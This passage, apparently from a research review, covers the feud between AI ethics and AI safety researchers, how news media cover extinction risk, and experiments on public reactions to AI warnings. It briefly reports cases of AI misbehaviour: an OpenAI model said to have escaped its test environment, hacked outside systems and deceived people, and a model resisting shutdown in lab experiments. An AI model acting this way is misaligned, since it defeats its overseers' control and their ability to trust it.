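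The audit tested software for unfair treatment of job applicants, the kind of present-day harm that ethics researchers want companies to investigate. Young and colleagues still distrusted it because of who had funded it and who had set its scope. A lab that moved its funding from extinction risk to bias research could expect the same objections from them.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose listed authors, among them Gebru and Mitchell, objected within days.

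Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They supported some proposals in the letter calling for an AI pause, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In its summary, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, blames the harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. On this view, talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from those people and corporations to the machines.

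Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters and that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Axbom (2023) quoted the part of the reply that called the institute a "longtermist organization". Longtermists hold that protecting the very long-run future is among the most important moral aims, and the reply associated them with a vision of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people.

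The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power. It cited its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match human abilities, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right. The reply addressed the charge that the institute neglected present harms, but not the question of donors.

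AI ethics researchers' objection that safety research focuses on "imagined" dangers is weaker now that AI models have entered outside databases without permission, but their objection about who benefits does not depend on what the models can do.

The pause letter was an outside group's demand on the labs, so the reaction to it is only indirect evidence about the labs' own credibility. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, is better evidence because lab leaders, including Amodei, signed it. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

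An essay on the website fast.ai, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), asked whether the signatories believed their own words. It argued that if the industry leaders among them thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In effect, the critics wanted proof of sincerity that involved some sacrifice, and signing one sentence involved almost none. The institute's FAQ offered a possible defence, that labs might welcome a pause but feel forced by competition to continue. That could explain why no lab would stop alone, but it gives no reason to resist rules that bind them all.

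In June the journal Nature published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to compete, which brought investment to technology companies and weakened the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of doomsday let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

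Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that *Nature* had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the warnings are mistaken, heeding them wastes some time and attention, whereas wrongly dismissing them could do irreversible harm. This argument is strongest if ignoring the warnings is the only possible error. Ethics researchers would reply that neglecting present harms also does damage, and that this damage is certain. The argument also doesn't answer *Nature*'s second objection, because a small group can dominate discussion of a real risk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *Time*, was more conciliatory, arguing that people who fear catastrophe should talk about present harms as well.

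### The argument over TESCREAL

The 2023 critics mostly attacked what the labs' leaders said. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) and attacked what the labs are trying to build. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to technology that transforms or replaces the present human condition.

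Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a defined use, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost any intellectual task, has no defined use. Gebru and Torres concluded that nobody can properly test it for safety. They traced companies' ambition to build it anyway through the seven movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. They thought that discriminatory attitudes had survived along the way, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They recommended building systems for specific tasks, which people can test.

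If critics who think nobody should try to build AGI are right, a lab can't earn their trust by changing what its safety team studies. Even excellent, sincere work on loss of control would serve a project they oppose, so only a lab that gave up AGI could satisfy them.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than the part about testing. An idea can have ugly origins and still be correct, and someone can worry about losing control of AI without holding any of the seven beliefs. The point about testing doesn't depend on the history. Labs partly answer it by testing their models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but passing those tests can't show that a general-purpose system is safe in uses that nobody thought to test.

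### Attempts at reconciliation

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggested separating two issues that the disputants kept conflating: how serious a particular risk is, and the politics of discussing it. Mitchell's remark about who benefited from the pause letter concerns the politics, so someone could accept everything the letter said about future systems and still agree with her.

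In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose earlier letter had set off that year's dispute, published another letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice. It called for three US policies to address both current and future harms (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Open Letters*).

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that much of the work addresses practical faults in current systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their inputs. They warned that equating safety with preventing human extinction could exclude researchers who don't share that fear, mislead the public about the field and create resistance to useful safety measures. For labs, this suggests that some of the hostility towards safety work is a reaction to its most speculative part.

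Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh returned to the subject in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, and used a language model to judge how much each paper engaged with the other field and whether it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the papers whose full text they could obtain, 95.4% barely engaged with the other field. Another 72 mentioned both fields' concerns but did little to connect them, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 tried to discredit the other field.

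| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Set out to discredit it | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Try to join the two fields' concerns | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to be hostile, but that amounts to about 26 papers. The classification is also less certain than the percentages make it look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their labels matched the model's only moderately. They then reread the disputed cases alongside the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments, so the higher agreement they finally reported is not an independent check. One of Kasirzadeh's affiliations is Google DeepMind, which critics who share Young's view would want to know.

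Their paper is still the best evidence of what the fields have in common. Researchers in both worry about opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. They engage most directly with each other on value alignment, where safety researchers look for ways to make a model follow human values and ethics researchers ask whose values those are. Hardly any of the papers that engage with the other field deal with technical robustness.

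The arguments of 2023 continue, and AlgorithmWatch and Sarah Shoker both restated the distraction charge in 2026. But many of the labs' harshest critics now come from the safety side, so distrust of the labs no longer distinguishes the two communities. OpenAI angered safety researchers when it closed a safety team in 2024, much as Google had angered ethics researchers. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had collected the lab leaders' signatures three years earlier, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

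### Whose opinions the quarrel records

Google's critics defended research on present-day harms that the company had tried to stop. In 2023 the critics answered two public statements, and in 2024 Gebru and Torres challenged the labs' ultimate goal. None of them was reacting to a lab's research on extinction or model welfare. The record shows what some experts think of companies that talk about extinction, but it contains very little on how they judge a specific safety paper from a lab, and hostility to such talk need not extend to the research.

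The people who speak publicly in this dispute are also unusual. They had studied the subject for years, several had lost jobs or given up money over it, and journalists sought them out because they disagreed. About 7,000 people signed the protest over Gebru's removal from Google, but no one knows how many read it and declined to sign, or how many researchers didn't change their opinion of Google and said nothing. Anyone whose trust in a lab rose after the extinction statement had little reason to say so in an open letter.

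Members of the public who share the critics' distrust might not share their reasons. Conference sponsorship and the ideological origins of AGI matter a great deal to Young or Torres, but someone worried about losing a job may never have heard of either issue. The critics' objections could still have influenced public opinion if journalists reported them alongside the warnings.

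## How the news covers speculative AI risks

Most people who heard about the disputes of 2023 heard about them from journalists. Critics of the labs think the news gave extinction far too much space, and Amodei thinks social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. Researchers have since counted what the news contains. Their counts don't fit the first complaint well and have little bearing on the second.

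### Frames and how researchers count them

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that shapes how people understand it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives an example from the history of recycling. In the decades after the Second World War, the phrase "resource recovery" grouped recycling with burning rubbish. Recyclers promoted "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and their industry grew rapidly. Journalists covering a model that deceives its testers have a similar choice. They can present the news as a serious warning, which makes the lab look candid, or as a publicity stunt, which makes it look cynical.

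Journalists also influence people by choosing which subjects to cover, an effect communication scholars call agenda-setting. The distraction hypothesis is mainly a claim about agenda-setting, while Amodei's complaint is about framing.

Researchers study how the news covers speculative AI risks through content analysis. They collect a sample of articles and write a codebook, a list of defined categories. At least two people then label some of the same material separately, and the researchers measure how closely they agree. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Many recent studies use a language model to label the rest and test its labels against the human ones. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are right.

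Small choices of method can change what a study of news coverage finds. Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 newspaper articles but analysed only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot". When they analysed whole articles instead, they found fewer topics specific to AI.

### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzes English-language articles about AI that news sites in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk, then sorted the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

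| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, emotional harm |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Hate speech, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

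Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles that reported harm, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the original 42,853 articles about AI, which included those that reported no harm.

Even these figures may be too high. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 statements about harm by hand, with close agreement (alpha = 0.97), and put 38 under existential risk. GPT-4o's precision and recall on that category imply that it found 36 of the 38 and wrongly added 12 others. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6% than 7%. The instructions printed in the paper also define existential threats, apparently by accident, as unequal access to AI. GPT-4o must have relied mostly on the category's name, but the error could explain some of the wrong labels.

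The table ranks only some harms, because the researchers dropped six other categories, including faults in how systems operate, when GPT-4o proved too unreliable at spotting them. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted and missed most of those behind paywalls, so newspapers that officials may read closely are under-represented. The count also treats a front-page warning and a passing remark equally, and it can miss risks that are only hinted at. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons, which can suggest catastrophe without mentioning extinction.

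Warnings about AI in the news became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited free news sites, published in the six months before and after the November 2022 launch. They used software that identifies the type of situation a word evokes, such as danger or warning. The share of articles containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became about three times as common.

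Two coders then read 400 sentences containing such language. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count, and some of these may refer to extinction. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement, which appeared the day before.

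More recent figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to communications departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) examined 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in the first half of 2026 and tracked 16 storylines about AI, including AI as an existential threat. The four most common were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the international arms race; neither existential threat nor discrimination was among them. Positive articles fell from 57% of the total in 2025 to 47%, but Sanchis attributed the criticism of AI mainly to matters such as cybercrime, lawsuits, lost jobs and military use. The study ended before the lab leaders' warnings of September 2026, and the share of coverage devoted to catastrophe may have risen since.

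### Differences between outlets and countries

Coverage of existential risk varies with an outlet's politics. In Allaham and colleagues' worldwide sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about AI harm and 6.8% of left-wing outlets'. The political ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website.

The same researchers looked more closely at 7,893 articles from 69 American sites in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). One of their categories combined unreliable AI systems with dangerous ones. Within it, left-wing outlets wrote mostly about weak safeguards and unreliable products, while right-wing outlets wrote about the end of humankind and loss of control over civilisation. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets. This study and the worldwide one used the same news database and covered the same months, so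 they probably share many articles and can't serve as independent confirmation of each other.

Right-wing outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than left-wing ones, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9%. But right-wing outlets often complained about chatbots biased against conservatives and a Google model that drew America's founders as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported wrongful arrests and mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour. A lab that publishes research on bias could therefore look responsible to some readers and politically motivated to others.

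Coverage in the English-language press differed modestly between countries. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles about harm and 6.7% of North American ones. State media can differ far more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes an analysis that found state-aligned Chinese media almost never mentioned risk and steadily emphasized optimism and national pride.

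### Who speaks in AI news

Technology companies dominated British AI news years before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

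Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research from several countries and concludes that coverage was generally positive, led by industry sources and often too ready to believe them. It also discusses the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks journalists have stirred up an "AI panic" by emphasizing extinction over current problems. Both views could be accurate, since they may describe different articles.

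*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was cautious and focused more on AI's current effects than on speculative future ones. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This suggests that independent sources affect the tone of coverage, although journalists may also seek out critics mainly for stories that already look controversial.

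CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles from 2025 and allows a rough comparison between labs. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it substantially more favourable coverage than its rivals. Anthropic's visibility rose sharply in the first half of 2026. Sanchis credited its clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls, and thought its long-standing safety message had finally convinced people because the company's actions matched it. The timing supports the clashes as a cause. But a dispute with the Pentagon is news whatever a company has said about safety, and greater visibility does not show that readers believed Anthropic.

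### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In late 2023, after months of heavy news coverage of extinction risk from AI, someone who worked in AI governance tried to test whether this attention was distracting people from AI's present harms. This person admitted being closer to the safety community.

One study used Google search figures from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about present-day harms and the people who campaign against them. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and an equal rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. For most other subjects, the estimate was too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect.

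The other evidence supported the same conclusion. Critics such as Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the months of heavy coverage. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR, Gebru's institute. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. As a counterexample, the author noted that three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November concerned subjects related to extinction.

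None of this is strong evidence, as the author acknowledged. The search estimates are valid only if general interest in AI was the one thing driving searches on both subjects. The author tested the method on five people known for work on AI safety. Searches for all five should have risen, but the method estimated a small fall for one of them, so estimates of that size probably mean little. ChatGPT had also made people curious about AI in general, so searches about discrimination could have grown, but by less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Bender may have gained followers because she was arguing against that talk, which would have publicized her more than the harms she studies. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the grants they made in August are weak evidence about the effect of headlines in May.

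Content analyses can't settle whether warnings about extinction displace news coverage of other AI harms. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the news covered a wider variety of specific harms as the warnings increased, which would be surprising if displacement were happening. But they did not set out to test for displacement, and Allaham and colleagues combined nearly three years of articles into a single figure for each risk, so their figures don't show changes over time. Researchers have turned to controlled experiments because content analyses can't show how much coverage discrimination would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

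### Amodei and the gloomy clips

In his August 2026 post, Amodei denied that he had been too negative, Ma reported. He pointed to essays in which he covers the risks and benefits of AI equally, and said social media clips often make his statements look excessively gloomy to get clicks.

No known study has compared clips of lab leaders with their full remarks, though one would not be very difficult to do. Researchers could transcribe a dozen long interviews, have coders rate each passage as hopeful or alarming, and then see which passages people shared most. If alarming passages made up a fifth of what Amodei said and four fifths of what people saw, he would have a good case that clips give a skewed picture of his views. Researchers would also need to distinguish clips that distort a remark from clips that only leave out others. A clip of his prediction about white-collar jobs might omit his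 hopes for medicine but still show what he said.

The closest evidence is about newspapers. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 12,924 articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The rest came up in the same searches but were mainly about something else. Two language models judged each article's tone and summarized its lesson, such as a need for caution or the value of innovation.

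North American articles about AI were negative 33.1% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but North American articles about other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, though this gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone. They concluded that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because the same models rated the tone and the lesson, and an article about a danger will usually be rated both negative and cautionary.

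This gives Amodei some support. American journalism tends towards gloom, and editors with that habit could be expected to choose his darker remarks. But newspapers differ from social media clips, and CARMA's figures partly contradict him. Sanchis found that chief executives generated the most positive coverage of AI in early 2026, and that podcasts were giving them more room for nuance. Amodei accounted for only 4% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, which supports his denial that he is to blame for the public's mood more than it supports his complaint about how the media treat him.

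### Model welfare and the labs' own research

None of these content analyses measures how journalists report on model welfare. Allaham and colleagues' detailed list of about 30 categories includes the loss of human creativity and damage to users' emotional health, but not harm to the models. The academic studies that state their sample dates cover news only up to 2024 or earlier, before Anthropic announced its welfare programme.

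Some studies examine whether journalists write about AI as if it had a mind. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, the share of sentences mentioning AI that described it as thinking, learning or speaking fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, although the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024 and reports that such language was present but not dominant. It suggests that writers sometimes used this language to criticise the technology and sometimes as shorthand. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "thinks" is not claiming that it might suffer. Anthis and colleagues come closer to that question by listing the nature of AI's mind, from passive tool to "digital mind", among three central debates about the technology, but they don't show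 how often newspapers discuss what anyone might owe to such a mind.

Few studies separate a lab's research from its executives' remarks. Under Allaham and colleagues' scheme, existential risk would include both an interview in which a chief executive mentions extinction and a report on an experiment in which a model resists shutdown. When the Reuters Institute described the coverage as dominated by industry, it grouped companies' research with their products and announcements. CARMA compared the overall public image of Anthropic and OpenAI. These studies might therefore show no change if a lab doubled its published work on extinction or stopped publishing it.

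News coverage of AI does not show what the public thinks. In almost 70% of the countries CARMA surveyed for its report on 2025, the media conveyed more trust in AI than the public felt. The following year, Sanchis compared the coverage with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. Public trust in AI had risen from 26% to 30%, while expressions of trust in AI had declined in the news. Coverage of autonomous weapons was overwhelmingly negative, yet more than a third of the people surveyed were at least somewhat comfortable with their use.

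## Experiments that show people warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether warnings about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, but there was no consistent sign that they worried less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

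### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political views, and nobody could take part twice.

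Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to human survival. A second read five about the harm AI does today, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

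Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated only what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked about each separately, and in June they asked all three questions. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, three or four would probably look significant by luck, so they also reported P-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low P-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

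The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, with adjusted P-values in brackets.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
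| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The effect on beliefs about extinction is the most reliable. It appeared in both February and June on the five-point scale, though on the ten-point scale it was not significant after the adjustment. In February the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the control group read nothing, so any bad news about AI may have had this effect.

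The only result that favours the hypothesis came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, but its adjusted P-value was just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment found no such fall, and its figures imply that five headlines are unlikely to cause a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The article's title is still stronger than the evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

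Critics of the labs could accept all these results and keep their main complaint. A survey participant can rate every danger as equally serious, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank harms, which forces a choice, but they judge the hypothesis by the ratings. They also questioned people straight after a single reading, while Kayser-Bril's argument concerns officials who heard about extinction for months. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that warnings about the future make ordinary readers care less about present harms, but they don't test whether such warnings change what governments spend their time on.

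### How far a warning moves people's estimates

Earlier, smaller studies also found that a warning makes people more worried about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one from early 2023 by Alexia Georgiadis, who worked for that organisation, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting Americans and Dutch people through Prolific. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

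Georgiadis also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. More than 90% did not mention AI or robots, and typically named climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. After the article or video, an average of 40% added AI to their list or moved it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The items included television clips of Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and a Salon article that questioned why society entrusts the technology to tech chief executives. People trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels, but the study did not compare their trust in the companies the Salon article criticized.

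Georgiadis had no control group. Someone who estimates a risk, watches a frightening video about it and then answers the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. She also did not follow up with participants, and relied instead on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same design with a much less typical audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and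 after the event.

The 89 participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people kept the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

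| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which is plausible, since experts have already heard the arguments. But the expert group was so small that the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people. Participants also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

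These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask people to assume unimpeded development. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and there was no comparison group that heard a different lecture. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this, including that the audience may have felt some pressure to agree. The results show that a long, face-to-face argument can change the views of some interested listeners. Soares leads a non-profit organisation and opposes the labs' main project, so the results are weak evidence of how the same audience would respond to the argument if it came from a lab.

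### Worry without action

A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which warnings would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling, so a typical participant saw every message about three times.

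Messages about jobs came first on average, and messages about children were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last, ranking worst or second worst in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People evidently don't reject every warning about catastrophe, and may find a weapon easier to imagine than a machine that escapes control.

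This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not. However, it shows only how messages rank against each other, not how many people each would persuade on its own or move to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift its average considerably. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, midway between liked and disliked.

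Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak result for the extinction message with three findings from psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Several of them work for groups that want the public to press for strong AI rules, and they take extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want that message to fail.

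In its funding proposal, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, the research organisation Social Change Lab planned a trial to compare several AI harms and record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder, reports the results. In March 2026 the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

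Because the top harm scores exactly 100, the index probably measures the harms against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The essay also notes that about 300 people joined the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, in London, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest.

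Jobs ranked first in the American test but only in the middle of the British index. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people who cared deeply about their jobs still saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

These results are consistent. Reading about extinction raises people's estimates of the danger, which start low for most of the public, but their other worries remain and are usually larger. When researchers ask what would make people act, those larger, more familiar worries rank higher. For example, a man in Ohio might raise his estimate of the chance of extinction from 13% to 20% after watching a video, still think his employer is likely to replace him with software, and sign only a petition about the data centre near his house.

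### Who gives the warning

None of the experiments so far varied who was speaking, although the argument over labs' credibility depends on the speaker's identity. The most relevant evidence comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI in July and August 2026.

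The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the appeal to these men with an account of a real event, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and used deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The same predictions listeners had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

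This is the only one of these studies in which people judged warnings from lab leaders, and it suggests that such warnings persuade people less than an actual incident does. But for the August round, Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. The rounds were at least two weeks apart and had no random assignment, so removing the executives may not explain all of the difference. Even in July, participants supported six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

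Engagious also tested an optimistic script that promised huge gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims, which fits Amodei's view that people now hear promises of an AI cure for cancer as deception. The test doesn't show that participants would think better of a lab that talked about the risks.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the source of a message about AI affects people's views, though their experiment was not about labs. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read one of four short texts, which described either how AI helps the environment or how much energy it uses, and were attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The content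 of the text changed their ratings a great deal, but its source had hardly any effect.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The negative text also made people about 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and reduced how much they said they would use AI in future. This is evidence against the view that all warnings work as advertising, although a warning about electricity bills, unlike one about extinction, doesn't imply that the product is powerful.

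Scientists and journalists both claim to be independent, so participants had little reason to treat them differently. They would have more reason to doubt a lab, since it profits from the technology. If Brodeur and colleagues split their sample evenly, about 430 people read each text, too few to reliably detect a small difference between messengers.

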